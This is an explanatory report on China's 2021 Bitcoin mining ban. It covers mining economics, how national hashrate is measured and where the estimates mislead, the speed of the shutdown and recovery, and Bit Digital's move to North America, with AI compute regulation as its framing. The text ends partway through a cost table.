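# What cryptocurrency mining bans reveal about the relocation of large compute operations

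## Why miners can move and why a ban elsewhere pays them

Bitcoin mining is the computation that creates new bitcoins and secures the payment records of Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central bank. Firms mine in halls and container parks full of specialised machines, which need a lot of electricity and little else. China hosted more of these machines than any other country until its government banned mining in 2021. Some owners then shipped their machines abroad, and others kept mining in secret.

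The episode is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI also depends on large, power-hungry computing sites that a government might want to restrict. A developer makes an AI model in a training run, a long computation on many linked chips. Most of these chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), general-purpose processors that do many calculations in parallel. They are housed in AI data centres, which supply power, cooling and fast connections between the chips. A training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it performs, and a law can use that number as a threshold.

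That leaves the questions of how fast a kind of computing moves when a government bans it, where it goes, and whether the answers from mining also apply to AI. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) suggests that AI data centres may be less mobile than mines, though cloud companies can send computing jobs to another site without moving any hardware.

### How mining works

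Bitcoin's software groups payments into blocks and links the blocks in a chain. To add the next block, a miner feeds its contents into a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a fixed-length number that looks random. The result has to fall below a target. Any change to the input gives a completely different output, so miners can only guess, changing a spare number in the block and hashing again until a result is low enough. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) compares this to a lottery in which computing power produces the tickets. When the network makes about 800 quintillion (8 × 10²⁰) guesses a second, finding a valid result takes about 480 sextillion (4.8 × 10²³) guesses on average. Anyone can check that result with a single hash.

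Hashrate is the number of guesses per second made by a site, a country or the whole network. For a country or the network, it is usually measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a million million million guesses a second. A petahash per second (PH/s) is a thousandth of that, about what four or five recent machines produce together.

The first miner to find a valid hash collects 3.125 new bitcoins, an amount that halves roughly every four years, plus the fees that users attached to their payments. Adding machines speeds up block production only until the software next resets the difficulty, which is how hard a valid hash is to find. The reset happens every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks. Difficulty goes up if those blocks arrived faster than one every ten minutes on average, and down if they arrived slower. Miners worldwide therefore share a nearly fixed total of about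 144 block rewards a day, however many miners there are.

Early miners used ordinary processors and then GPUs. Bitcoin miners now use ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), chips built for one task. Miners of Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, kept using GPUs until 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system without mining. A GPU has other uses, but a Bitcoin ASIC can only mine Bitcoin and a few similar coins, so under a ban its owner has to sell it, ship it elsewhere, run it illegally or write it off.

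A miner working alone might wait years to win a reward, so almost all miners join a mining pool, a service that combines the hashrate of many miners and splits the rewards. The pool's server sends out work, the machines send back near-misses as proof of effort, and the pool pays miners in proportion. *What Drives Crypto Mining?* (Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026) puts the ten largest pools at about 95% of Bitcoin's hashrate in January 2025. Many owners also keep their machines at a hosting site, a building or container park with power and cooling, where an operator runs them. The owner, the machine and the pool can easily be in three different countries.

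### What a machine earns when others shut down

Because the pot is fixed, the income from one unit of hashrate is a simple division:

revenue per unit of hashrate per day = (blocks per day × reward per block × coin price) ÷ network hashrate

Miners call this figure the hashprice. According to Luxor, a mining-services company, most pools use the bitcoin version of it to pay their members. *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (品傳媒, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives a network of 1,033 EH/s, a coin price of about $59,200 and average fees of 0.0265 bitcoin per block for late November 2026. At those values, all miners together earned 144 × 3.15 × $59,200, or about $26.9 million a day. Divided by 1,033,000 PH/s, that is $26 a day for each PH/s. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reports that the hashprice had fallen below $20 by 6 December. It changes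 quickly, but the ratios below do not depend on its level.

Now suppose a government shuts down half the network the day after a difficulty reset. At first the remaining miners gain nothing. Their share of each day's blocks doubles, but with half the guesses being made, blocks arrive every twenty minutes and there are only 72 a day. Each PH/s still earns $26. At that pace the 2,016 blocks take 28 days instead of 14. Then difficulty halves, the network returns to 144 blocks a day, and the same pot goes to half as many machines:

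$26.9 million ÷ 516,500 PH/s = $52 per PH/s per day

If the shutdown comes halfway through a period, the next reset comes 14 days later but lowers difficulty by only a third, because miners found half of the period's blocks at normal speed. The following reset makes the rest of the correction.

When competitors shut down, a miner's profit changes much more than its revenue in percentage terms, because its electricity bill does not rise. Electricity made up 81% of cash costs in Cambridge Judge Business School's survey of 49 mining firms, at a median price of $45 per megawatt-hour. The table applies that price to machines of different efficiency, measured in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy needed for a trillion guesses. The Antminer S21 Pro, a 2024 model, uses about 15 J/TH, according to Learn Bitcoin's entry *Revenue per TH/s*.

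| Machine | Electricity per PH/s per day | Margin at $26 | Margin at $52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 J/TH | $16.20 | $9.80 | $35.80 |
| 20 J/TH | $21.60 | $4.40 | $30.40 |
| 30 J/TH | $32.40 | −$6.40 | $19.60 |

Doubling revenue multiplies the 20 J/TH machine's margin by roughly seven. The 30 J/TH machine, which its owner would have switched off before the shutdown, is now profitable. Owners elsewhere can therefore restore some of the lost hashrate by plugging old equipment back in, so a recovery in network hashrate does not by itself prove that miners relocated.

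Pay per unit of hashrate moves inversely with difficulty at every reset. On 27 November 2026, difficulty rose by 7.61% and pay per unit of hashrate fell by 7.08%, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). An exact inverse relation would produce a fall of about 7.1%, since one divided by 1.0761 is 0.929.

A larger and messier case came in April 2021, when a flood at a coal mine led to a blackout in part of the Chinese region of Xinjiang and took about 35% of the world's hashrate offline. In *A Chinese province powered 8% of all Bitcoin mining* (Barrett, 2021), Whit Gibbs, head of the mining-services firm Compass Mining, says that mining becomes easier and more profitable for those still online. This is true only after difficulty has fallen. A short outage earns other miners little beyond any rise in fees while blocks are slow, but a ban lasts long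 enough for them to get the full benefit.

Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* that higher pay outside the banned area attracts machines, including those the ban idled, and that each arrival lowers the pay of the rest. The process stops when the last machine to join only covers its costs. If nothing else has changed, the hashrate is then back to its level before the ban. The extra income is therefore temporary, and most of it goes to whoever plugs in first, so owners of idle ASICs have good reason to move quickly.

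The hashprice doubles only if nothing else changes. If news of the ban halved the coin price, the two effects would cancel and the hashprice would stay at $26. The machines also need somewhere to plug in. A doubled hashprice makes a new site worth building, but the site still has to be built. In the Cambridge survey, 47% of firms called a shortage of places to deploy machines a high or very high constraint on their growth, and 45% said the same of logistics.

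### What decides where the machines go

*Spatial analysis of global Bitcoin mining* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2022) attributes miners' choice of location to local costs, since revenue is nearly the same everywhere. It separates the decision to buy machines from the decision to keep running them. Before buying, a miner counts all costs, including hardware and site setup. After buying, the miner keeps the machines on as long as revenue covers running costs, mainly electricity. An owner under a ban has already paid for the machines, so moving makes sense whenever the expected margin at the new site exceeds the cost of moving and setting up there.

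Studies find that electricity price is the main factor in where miners locate. *Local electricity price effects of Bitcoin mining in renewable-rich energy systems* (Gill, Stinner and Tyrell, 2026) compared American states on electricity prices, energy capacity, industry and economic conditions, and found that only the average industrial electricity price significantly predicted where miners went. Komaromi and colleagues tracked mining hardware through customs records and found that cheap electricity and a cool climate, which lowers cooling costs, influence which countries import it.

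To use cheap power, a large mining site usually needs a grid connection, which is the approved right and the physical equipment to take a given amount of power. The American facilities in Gill and colleagues' data average 82.5 megawatts, and the biggest, at Rockdale in Texas, reaches 700. Miners in the surrounding county took over a former Alcoa aluminium works because its substation and transmission lines were already there. Ibañez and colleagues say mining is mobile partly because it doesn't depend on the grid, since a miner can run machines directly off a gas well or a remote generator. That can work for a few containers of machines, but a site drawing hundreds of megawatts usually needs a substation, and a country's worth of displaced machines needs many such sites.

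Laws affect both the costs and the risks of mining. Sun and colleagues mention that Plattsburgh, New York, temporarily banned mining, while Austin, Texas, welcomed it. In the Cambridge survey, 47% of firms reported high or very high concern about hostile government action, compared with 57% for long-run increases in energy prices.

Most of what keeps other industries in place hardly matters to bitcoin miners. They don't need to be near customers, since every bitcoin sells at the same world price, and they need few staff. The link to the pool carries little data, though George and colleagues point out that delay on the line costs some revenue, so miners prefer a server that is not too far away. Sun and colleagues looked at the records of one leading pool from June 2018 to May 2019 and found miners at more than 6,000 locations in 139 countries and regions, including Tahiti and Malawi. Yet most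 mining happens where power is cheap, and it is highly concentrated. When Sun and colleagues divided the globe into 7,205 cells, 18 cells held 61.8% of the hashrate.

### Seasonal moves inside China

Chinese miners had been moving machines in bulk for years before the national ban. Sichuan and Yunnan, in the south-west, have large hydropower dams. In the wet season, from about May to October, the dams produce more electricity than the region can easily use, and generators sold the surplus to miners at a discount. When the rains ended and prices rose, miners moved their machines north to Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, where coal plants run all year.

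Sichuan's share of Chinese hashrate rose from 14.9% at the start of the 2020 wet season to 61.1% at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%, according to Rauchs (2021) in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*. If the national total held steady, close to half of it moved between provinces within a season. Using the same data source, George and colleagues put the combined share of Sichuan and Yunnan at 63% in the wet months and 30% in the dry months.

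Gibbs told Barrett that miners shut down for a few weeks at least twice a year to make the trip. If each shutdown lasted two or three weeks, they gave up about 8 to 12% of a year's mining for cheaper power, which suggests that the power price matters a lot to them.

Miners also moved in response to local bans. Inner Mongolia, with about 8% of the world's hashrate, gave its miners two months' notice in March 2021. By early May, Da Hongfei, founder of the Chinese blockchain platform Neo, said most of them had gone to Sichuan.

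The seasonal moves are strong evidence that the machines are mobile, but weaker evidence about a national ban. The seasonal movers knew the date months ahead and stayed in one country, so they didn't have to clear customs. Most importantly, they moved between existing sites with racks and power ready. Miners leaving China in the summer of 2021 could not count on any of these advantages.

### China's position before the ban

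Cheap power had made China the centre of the industry. *The Looming Threat of China* (2018) cites an early 2018 estimate that the electricity to mine one bitcoin cost two-thirds as much there as in the United States. The main ASIC manufacturers were Chinese too. Rauchs puts China's share of the network's hashrate at 75.5% in September 2019.

By April 2021, the month before the national crackdown began, China's share had already fallen to 46%. Over the same period, the United States' share rose from 4.1% to 16.8% and Kazakhstan's from 1.4% to 8.2%. Most of the fall in China's share seems to have come from growth abroad, and relatively little from machines leaving China. The whole network ran at about 97 EH/s at the end of 2019 and 143 EH/s at the end of 2020. Applying China's two shares to those totals gives about 73 EH/s at the earlier point and 66 EH/s at the later one, though this estimate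 is rough because the dates of the shares and totals don't match.

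## How the location of mining is measured and where the data mislead

A figure such as 66 EH/s for China just before the ban is the network's total hashrate multiplied by China's share. Anyone can estimate the total from public block data, even if miners hide their location. The share is much less certain because blocks don't reliably record the country where they were mined. Researchers have to estimate it from pool data, machine sales or surveys, and miners who fear a government have reason to mislead them.

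### Estimating the network's hashrate

Analysts work backwards from the blocks that miners find. Difficulty is a number that compares the current target with the easiest one, at which a valid hash takes 2³² guesses (about 4.3 billion) on average. Coin Metrics' *Hash Rate* gives the standard formula:

hashrate = (blocks in a day ÷ 144) × difficulty × 2³² ÷ 600 seconds

The part after the brackets is the hashrate that would produce the normal 144 blocks a day, which is 7.16 EH/s for every trillion of difficulty. The part in brackets corrects for days when miners find more or fewer blocks.

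Take 27 June 2021, in the middle of the Chinese shutdown. Difficulty stood at 19.93 trillion until 3 July, according to Hashrate Index's *The Hashrace Begins* (2021), so a normal day's blocks would have meant 142.7 EH/s. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives 57.47 EH/s for that day, the lowest value of the whole episode. Working back through the formula, miners must have found only 58 blocks:

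(58 ÷ 144) × 142.7 EH/s = 57.5 EH/s

That number is noisy, because finding a block is a matter of luck. When random events happen independently at a steady rate, the count typically misses its average by about the square root of that average. For 144 blocks the square root is 12, an error of about 8%. Averaging over more days reduces it:

| Period | Expected blocks | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
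| 1 day | 144 | 8.3% |
| 3 days | 432 | 4.8% |
| 7 days | 1,008 | 3.1% |
| 30 days | 4,320 | 1.5% |

The errors are larger when miners find blocks more slowly. At 58 blocks a day, the typical error is 13%, or more than 7 EH/s. The lowest day of a month also tends to be one when miners, by chance, found fewer blocks than expected.

Hashrate estimates become unreliable over shorter periods. In *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?*, Lopp calculated 4,470 EH/s from one quickly found block, when the actual rate was about 350. The latest 1,000 blocks gave 342 EH/s. The latest 10,000 gave 322, which was too low because the average included weeks when fewer machines were running. After a sudden shutdown, a long average is too high and hides part of the fall.

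The seven-day average hashrate on that same Sunday in June was 91 EH/s, according to K33's *23-minute blocks* (2021). A steady 91 EH/s would have produced about 92 blocks a day, and chance alone would very rarely produce as few as the 58 mined that day. Hashrate was probably below the week's average that day, but one day's block count can't show by how much.

Difficulty is a steadier measure because each reset reflects the average hashrate over the previous 2,016 blocks. The Block's *It hasn't been this easy to mine bitcoin since January 2020* (2021) reports a difficulty of 25.05 trillion in mid-May and 13.67 trillion in mid-July. Those values convert to 179 and 98 EH/s, a fall of 45%. Comparing the mid-May figure with the one-day low would give a fall of 68%.

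### How Cambridge maps miners

The best-known source for each country's share of mining is the mining map of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at Cambridge Judge Business School. The figures for China's share before the ban come from this map.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* describes how the centre estimates where mining takes place. When a miner connects to a pool, the pool's server receives the miner's IP address, which identifies the internet connection and usually indicates its country. Each partner pool adds up its hashrate by country and sends Cambridge the distribution, without the IP addresses. Cambridge then combines the pools' data and assumes that the rest of the network is spread across countries in the same way.

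The partner pools covered between 32% and 38% of the network, depending on the period. They had agreed to take part rather than being chosen at random, and most had been headquartered in China, so the sample could be biased despite its size. Cambridge concedes that early versions of the map looked biased towards China. It still considers the sample a reasonable approximation, because Chinese pools charged low fees and attracted many foreign miners.

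The sample also changed when Foundry, an American pool, joined in February 2021. The measured US share rose from 10.55% to 21.81% between January and June that year, and some of the increase may come from adding a pool with many American customers.

Miners can also hide their location with a VPN (virtual private network) or a proxy server, which relays the connection so that the pool records the relay's address instead of the miner's. This happened in China even before the ban. One pool's data placed so much hashrate in the coastal province of Zhejiang that Cambridge spread it over the other Chinese provinces in proportion to their size.

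Network delay reduces mining revenue, so miners normally choose a nearby relay. This may make a machine appear to be in the wrong province, but usually still in the right country. Cambridge therefore thinks that hidden addresses distort the map only moderately, except after a shock that changes how much risk miners will accept.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin Mining Map* ends in January 2022, so the public series covers only the first seven months after China's 2021 ban.

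### China's two months at zero

The map shows zero hashrate in mainland China in July and August 2021. For September it shows 30.47 EH/s, or 22.29% of the network, second only to the United States.

When the zero figures for China came out, Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, noted that network hashrate had fallen by 38% in June, roughly China's earlier share. He took this as a sign that Chinese miners had all stopped at once, though he wrote only that "declared" mining had dropped to zero. By May 2022, after seeing the September figures, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thought it probable that a "non-trivial share" of Chinese miners had kept going behind foreign proxies. Finding or building hidden sites for 30 EH/s of machines takes longer than a month, whereas miners can change an internet address much faster. In Cambridge's account, miners used foreign relays while the ban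 was new, then grew more confident and switched to relays inside China, so the pools counted them as Chinese again.

Cambridge's own numbers support this. Dividing a country's hashrate by its share gives the network total behind the map, which was about 121 EH/s in August and 137 EH/s in September. The network grew by 16 EH/s while China's hashrate grew by more than 30 EH/s. Even if all of that network growth was in China, the other countries' combined hashrate on the map must have fallen by more than 14 EH/s. It is far more likely that these machines were in China all along and the map had placed them elsewhere than that foreign miners shut down that much capacity just as Chinese miners started up.

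Some of the misplaced machines were probably listed under Germany and Ireland. In August 2021 the map showed 4.68% of the network in Ireland and 4.48% in Germany, together about 11 EH/s, although Cambridge knew of no meaningful mining in either country. But the map still showed about 9 EH/s in the two countries in January 2022, so they can't account for much of China's sudden return. Most of the misplaced machines must have been listed under other countries.

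Russia's measured hashrate fell from 13.56 EH/s in August 2021 to 8.74 EH/s the following January, which surprised Cambridge because Russia has plenty of energy and borders China. Cambridge suggests that political risk deterred miners. Another possibility is that the August figure included machines in China that appeared to be in Russia because of their IP addresses. Whatever the reason for Russia's decline, the map's summer 2021 figures for countries that received Chinese miners may be too high.

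VPN use can't affect the network's total hashrate, so it doesn't cast doubt on the fall in that total. A large part of China's hashrate did go offline, but the map's figure of zero exaggerates how complete the shutdown was. George and colleagues still repeat that figure as fact in 2026. Their estimate of the ban's effect is less vulnerable to the error because it relies on electricity data.

### Shares and hashrate can move in opposite directions

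Canada's share of the network's hashrate fell from 9.55% in August 2021 to 6.48% in January 2022, even though its own hashrate rose from 11.54 to 12.15 EH/s. Canadian mining grew by 5%, but the whole network grew by 55% as machines that had gone offline in China came back online elsewhere.

When the whole network shrinks, a country's share can rise even as its hashrate falls. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates that China's hashrate fell from 120 to 115 EH/s between the second and third quarters of 2026, while its share rose from 12.0% to 12.2%. Norway entered the top ten in the same quarter because its hashrate stayed at about 16 EH/s while others' fell.

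For a study of relocation, a country's hashrate is usually a better measure than its share of the global total, which can fall just because other countries grew faster. But a country's hashrate can double without using more electricity, because newer machines make more guesses with the same power.

### Hashrate Index's estimates for 2025 and 2026

Now that the Cambridge map is no longer updated, the most detailed recent country figures come from Hashrate Index, Luxor's data service. Its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes estimating each country's share from a weighted blend of pool data, sales of mining machines and use of firmware, the software that controls a machine. Hashrate Index then multiplies these shares by a 30-day average of network hashrate.

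Luxor's blend of data can catch some miners that the Cambridge method misplaces, because a miner who hides behind a VPN may still show up in records of machine trades. But the quarterly updates don't give the weights, so outsiders can't reproduce the estimates, and they don't give an error range. It is also unclear how much of the market the data cover. Luxor presumably knows most about the customers who trade machines through it, use its pool or buy its firmware. In the 2025 Cambridge survey, its firmware ran on only 3.3% of the hashrate for which firms answered the firmware question.

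Some jumps in the series look more like changes in coverage than changes in mining. Pakistan went from 0.3 to 4 EH/s in one quarter, and Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, acknowledges that the index may have missed this mining before. The text also mistakenly lists China among the countries that lost share in the second quarter, although the published top-ten lists show its share rising from 11.7% to 12.0%.

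Joining this series to Cambridge's is risky because they use different inputs, and Cambridge's ended in January 2022, which leaves no month in 2025 or 2026 for checking one against the other. Kazakhstan, for example, had 24.79 EH/s in Cambridge's final month and about 22 EH/s in Hashrate Index's estimate for January 2026, a difference small enough that the change of method could account for all of it. The fall in Kazakhstan's share, from 13.22% to 2.1%, is far too large for that, but it mostly reflects growth in other countries. The combined data can show which countries mine a lot, which mine little, and when very large shifts occur, but smaller changes are safer to measure within one series.

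### The 2025 Cambridge survey

Cambridge has since surveyed 49 mining firms directly, from June to September 2024. About half of the companies that registered completed the survey. The 49 firms together had 268 EH/s, or 48% of the network's hashrate. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that 75.4% of their activity was in the United States.

The 75.4% is the American share of the activity that the 49 firms reported, not of all Bitcoin mining, and American companies were much more willing to take part than others. The survey collected no data from China. It put Russia at 2.3%, which Cambridge considers far too low, although its report at one point describes that figure as a share of global hashrate. Fox Business' *US solidifying itself as bitcoin mining hub* wrongly described the 75.4% as the American share of activity in North America. With Canada at 7.1% of reported activity, the United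 States' share of the two countries' total would be about 91%.

The survey gives a minimum for the American share of mining. If firms with 48% of the network had 75.4% of their activity in the United States, then about 36% of the whole network was there, before counting any American miner who didn't respond. The figure is approximate because Cambridge weighted countries by electricity use, not hashrate. Hashrate Index's estimates for 2026 are between 36.7% and 37.5%. Unless the survey included nearly every American miner or the American share fell after mid-2024, those estimates are somewhat too low.

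A second edition of the survey will cover slightly more than half the network, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026). The survey's lead researcher, Alexander Neumueller, said that more firms in places with abundant hydropower, such as Ethiopia, had taken part. Differences between the editions will therefore reflect who answered as well as where miners moved.

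### Electricity and customs records

Two other kinds of evidence don't depend on what miners tell pools or surveyors. One is electricity use, because a mining machine still draws power when a VPN hides its address. George and colleagues compare electricity use in China's main mining provinces with use in other provinces, before and after the ban, and do the same for American states. If electricity use in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the ban, the change in the difference between them measures the ban's effect.

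Electricity records work best for detecting large changes in mining. A province's electricity use also depends on weather, factories and everything else on the grid, so a modest amount of mining can go unnoticed. Off-grid mining may not appear in the records at all, and Cambridge names off-grid power as one of the main ways Chinese miners avoided detection.

Customs data track the machines themselves. George and colleagues look at Chinese exports and American imports of mining equipment, and compare the imports with those of similar electronics to separate the effect of the ban from general swings in trade. Equipment that crosses a border may sit in a warehouse for months before anyone plugs it in, and smuggled or mislabelled machines don't appear in the data. An increase in shipments can also include new machines that would have gone abroad even if no Chinese miner had moved.

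## How fast China's hashrate disappeared and how long recovery took

China closed most of its openly run Bitcoin mines in about four weeks in May and June 2021, and the network lost roughly half its hashrate. The network regained half of that loss by late September and came close to its old peak in December. The closures were quick because the authorities only had to cut off the power. Recovery took longer, partly because many machines reached other countries before there was power for them.

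### The orders to cut the power

The Chinese government had restricted cryptocurrency trading since 2017, but George and colleagues point out that none of those rules covered mining. Inner Mongolia made the first move against miners in February 2021, when it published draft rules that, according to George and colleagues, barred only new mines. In April, the news site Forkast reported that the region's planning agency would clear out every mining project by the end of the month.

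The national signal came on 21 May from a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet. Provincial governments then wrote the actual orders.

| Date in 2021 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| February | Inner Mongolia government | Publishes draft rules against new mines |
| 21 May | Financial Stability and Development Committee of the State Council | Promises a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading |
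| 25 May | Inner Mongolia government | Announces eight measures against mining |
| 9 June | Xinjiang officials | Order mines at industrial plants to shut down |
| 12 June | Yunnan Energy Bureau | Says it will cut miners' power and close firms that break the rules |
| 18 June | Two Sichuan agencies | Order local power companies to stop supplying mines immediately |

These four provinces held about 90% of Chinese mining. *Bitcoin Mining Leaves China* (Duan and Cheng, 2021) cites industry estimates of more than 100,000 miners in the country, far too many for officials to visit one by one. Inner Mongolia opened a platform for the public to report mining shortly before it proposed its penalties, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021). But large mines all depended on a much smaller number of electricity suppliers, which took instructions from the state.

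Loto Interactive, a Hong Kong-listed operator with three hosting sites in Sichuan, describes its shutdown in *Interim Results for the Six-Month Period Ended 30 June 2021* (2021). A local economic bureau sent a letter asking for help shutting down mining projects. A subsidiary of State Grid, the national grid company, then gave Loto written notice, and a hydropower company gave it verbal notice. By 21 June, three days after the provincial order, both of Loto's working sites had stopped. The third had been idle all year. Together the three sites had room for 225,000 machines.

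Sichuan acted last, and it had a lot to lose. The Block's *The challenge (and opportunity) for the bitcoin mining industry* (2021) reports that the province's energy regulator held a seminar with power plants and miners on 2 June about how closures would affect the local hydropower business. George and colleagues mention that miners may have expected softer enforcement there. The wet season had begun, so many machines had probably just arrived from the north when the order came.

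### How far the hashrate fell

Difficulty settings give a fairly steady record of the fall and the first part of the recovery. The table converts the values in CoinDesk (2021), Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Difficulty Adjustment Experiences 28% Drop, Largest Ever As Miners Exit China*, and a later report by Forkast.

| Period in 2021 | Average hashrate |
|---|---|
| Two weeks to mid-May | 179 EH/s |
| Two weeks to 13 June | 143 EH/s |
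| 13 June to 3 July | 103 EH/s |
| 3 to 18 July | 98 EH/s |
| Two weeks to about 21 September | 136 EH/s |
| Two weeks to about 5 October | 142 EH/s |

Hashrate fell fastest after 13 June, when Yunnan and Sichuan cut power to miners. The Bitcoin network's seven-day average dropped from 136 EH/s that day to 85 EH/s on 3 July, according to The Block's *Bitcoin network undergoes largest difficulty drop ever by nearly 28%*. Blocks took 13.9 minutes on average, and one on 1 July took 129 minutes. On 3 July the software lowered mining difficulty by 28%, the largest cut in Bitcoin's history.

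Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments*, report that hashrate fell 51.1% in total, from a peak around 15 May to a low at the start of July. The one-day low of 57.47 EH/s on 27 June was 68% below the mid-May peak of about 180 EH/s given in CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Records Largest Drop in History, Price Jumps*.

The two figures differ because luck distorts a single day's value. Hashrate fell 53%, from 180 EH/s to the seven-day low of 85 EH/s, which is close to the result in Ju and colleagues. FXStreet (2021) quotes a data provider whose figures fell 65%, from 197 EH/s in May to 68 EH/s in June, but about half is the better estimate.

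The drop in bitcoin's price, from nearly $65,000 in mid-April to $31,338 on 17 July, can't explain much of the fall in hashrate. A low enough price makes miners everywhere switch off, but few miners outside China had any reason to stop. Hashrate Index (2021) puts revenue on 17 July at $0.2787 a day per terahash per second, or $279 per PH/s. At $45 per megawatt-hour, a machine that uses 30 J/TH needs about $32 of electricity a day per PH/s, and even one using 250 J/TH would have covered its power bill.

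Forkast reports that Xinjiang's blackout in April cut the network's hashrate by 46% on its first day, nearly as much as the ban later did. That one-day figure is probably too high, but the outage was clearly very large. The blackout lasted about a week, and by mid-May the network had reached a new peak. The machines had stayed in their racks, so they could restart when the power returned.

### The recovery

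The seven-day average hashrate was back above 100 EH/s by 17 July. By early October difficulty had risen six times in a row, and on 8 December the hashrate was roughly 175 EH/s, about 3% below its May peak, according to FXStreet.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance says the network had "almost" recovered by 21 December, when daily hashrate reached 193.64 EH/s, 177 days after the low. FXStreet quoted a slightly higher figure, 197 EH/s, for May. In February 2022, daily hashrate set a record of 248.11 EH/s.

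The difficulty record also gives an estimate of when the network had regained half its lost hashrate. Hashrate fell from 179 to 98 EH/s, so the halfway point is about 138.5. The average was 136 EH/s in the two weeks to 21 September and 142 in the next two. Linear interpolation between the midpoints of those periods gives a halfway date around 20 September, 85 days after the one-day low. If the seven-day low of 85 EH/s is used instead, the halfway point is 132.5, which the network passed by mid-September. Either way, half the recovery took 11 or 12 weeks.

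Hashrate grew fairly steadily, by about 4 EH/s a week from mid-July to mid-September and a little over 3 EH/s a week from then until early December. If shipping had been the main delay, growth should have jumped once the first big shipments arrived. Steady growth fits better with hosting sites opening a few at a time, though monthly batches of new machines could produce the same pattern.

If hashrate changed in a straight line between these points, the network did about 9,000 EH/s-days less work from mid-May to 8 December than it would have done at a constant 179 EH/s (one EH/s-day is one EH/s running for a day). The whole pre-ban network would have needed about 50 days to do that much work.

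Without the ban, the network would probably have kept growing. It had added 46 EH/s during 2020 and another 36 EH/s in the first four and a half months of 2021. The loss equals about 66 days of computing at the pre-ban rate if growth had continued at the 2020 pace, or about 82 days at the faster 2021 pace. These estimates amount to 30 to 35% of what the network would have computed in those seven months.

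The network would have reached about 214 EH/s by mid-February 2022 on the slower trend and about 253 EH/s on the faster one. The February record was a single day's value, and luck can easily push a month's best day 15% above the underlying rate, so the network may still have been behind even the slower trend nine months after the crackdown began. But any estimate of growth without the ban is a guess, especially since the coin price had just halved.

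### The steps of a relocation

Bit Digital, a Nasdaq-listed mining company, is the best-documented case of a firm that moved. It had expected trouble and began shifting machines in October 2020, according to Forkast. On 30 April 2021, it still had 35,090 of its 43,606 machines in China. It stopped mining there on 21 June.

The Block's *BIT Digital is migrating 14,500 bitcoin miners to the US* (2021) reports that by 30 June, Bit Digital had sold about 11,000 machines that were expected to earn too little or were unfit for a long journey. Another 14,500 were on their way to the United States or waiting there for installation, and 9,484 were still in China. The company had therefore sold nearly a third of its Chinese fleet instead of moving it. The buyers may have run those machines abroad or in China.

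Shaking easily damages mining machines. *Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China in 'Great Mining Migration'* (Ostroff and Yu, 2021) describes a warehouse in Shenzhen where workers cleaned, tested, repaired and repacked machines that had arrived dirty and rusty from mines across the country. Owners in a hurry then sent them by air. A dealer told Duan and Cheng that specialised air freight cost 60 to 120 yuan per kilogram, about twenty times the rate by sea. At the lower price, shipping a 14-kilogram machine cost about $130.

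At the mid-July rate, a machine running at 57 terahashes per second, about the average in Bit Digital's fleet, earned $16 a day before electricity costs. Air freight therefore covered its extra cost if it got the machine running eight or nine days sooner, but the money was wasted if the machine then sat in a warehouse.

The United States charged a 25% tariff on computers from China. That came to $3,000 on a new $12,000 machine, far more than the air freight, but would have been much less on an old one. Bertex, a Chinese start-up that helped miners move, told Duan and Cheng that it knew legal ways to avoid the tariff.

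Bit Digital lost most of its time finding a site with power. All its machines had left China by 30 September and reached North America by 17 November, according to Bit Digital (2022), but only 27.8% of the fleet was running there at the end of December. CoinDesk (2022) reports that the share was 39.2% in mid-March and attributes the delay to securing electricity and preparing buildings.

The December figure amounts to 7,710 machines, fewer than the 8,516 that Bit Digital had already placed in the United States and Canada by the end of June. Six months after the shutdown, moving thousands of machines out of China had not increased the number the company had running in North America.

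In its update for the first quarter of 2022, Bit Digital (2022) lists 203.7 megawatts of contracted hosting power, of which 35.6 megawatts had been delivered. The hosts expected to deliver another 68 megawatts during the rest of the year. The host for the last 100 megawatts was still looking for a location.

Other miners had the same problem. Edward Evenson of the mining pool Slushpool wrote on Twitter in late May that miners with 300 to 400 megawatts of machines had contacted him. He told The Block, in an interview published on 3 June, that there was not enough vacant capacity abroad. Hosts could therefore charge more. Evenson said North American hosts often wanted 15 to 25% of the profit on top of the electricity price, whereas Chinese hosts had usually charged a fixed fee. Compute North, one of Bit Digital's hosts, told Ostroff and Yu that it had more requests from Chinese miners than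 it could accommodate. It was developing five new sites.

Bit Digital reported that 35.6 megawatts supported 0.544 EH/s of Bitcoin mining and a few Ethereum machines. At that ratio, rehousing the machines behind the 81 EH/s that the network lost would take about 5,300 megawatts, or more than fifty sites of 100 megawatts each.

**Building a new site.** Bitmain, the largest maker of mining machines, quoted 28 million yuan for a North American site that could hold roughly 3,500 current machines, according to Duan and Cheng. A similar site in China had cost 1 million to 3 million yuan. Transformers cost about four times as much in the United States as from Chinese manufacturers, and a builder who joined the queue could wait 14 months for one. Importing transformers from China didn't always work. One owner bought an American factory and brought in Chinese machines and transformers, but the voltages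 didn't match. Some builders saved time by stacking machines in converted shipping containers, but those also needed transformers and a power supply.

The costs differ widely when expressed per machine:

| Item | Approximate cost per machine |
|---|---|
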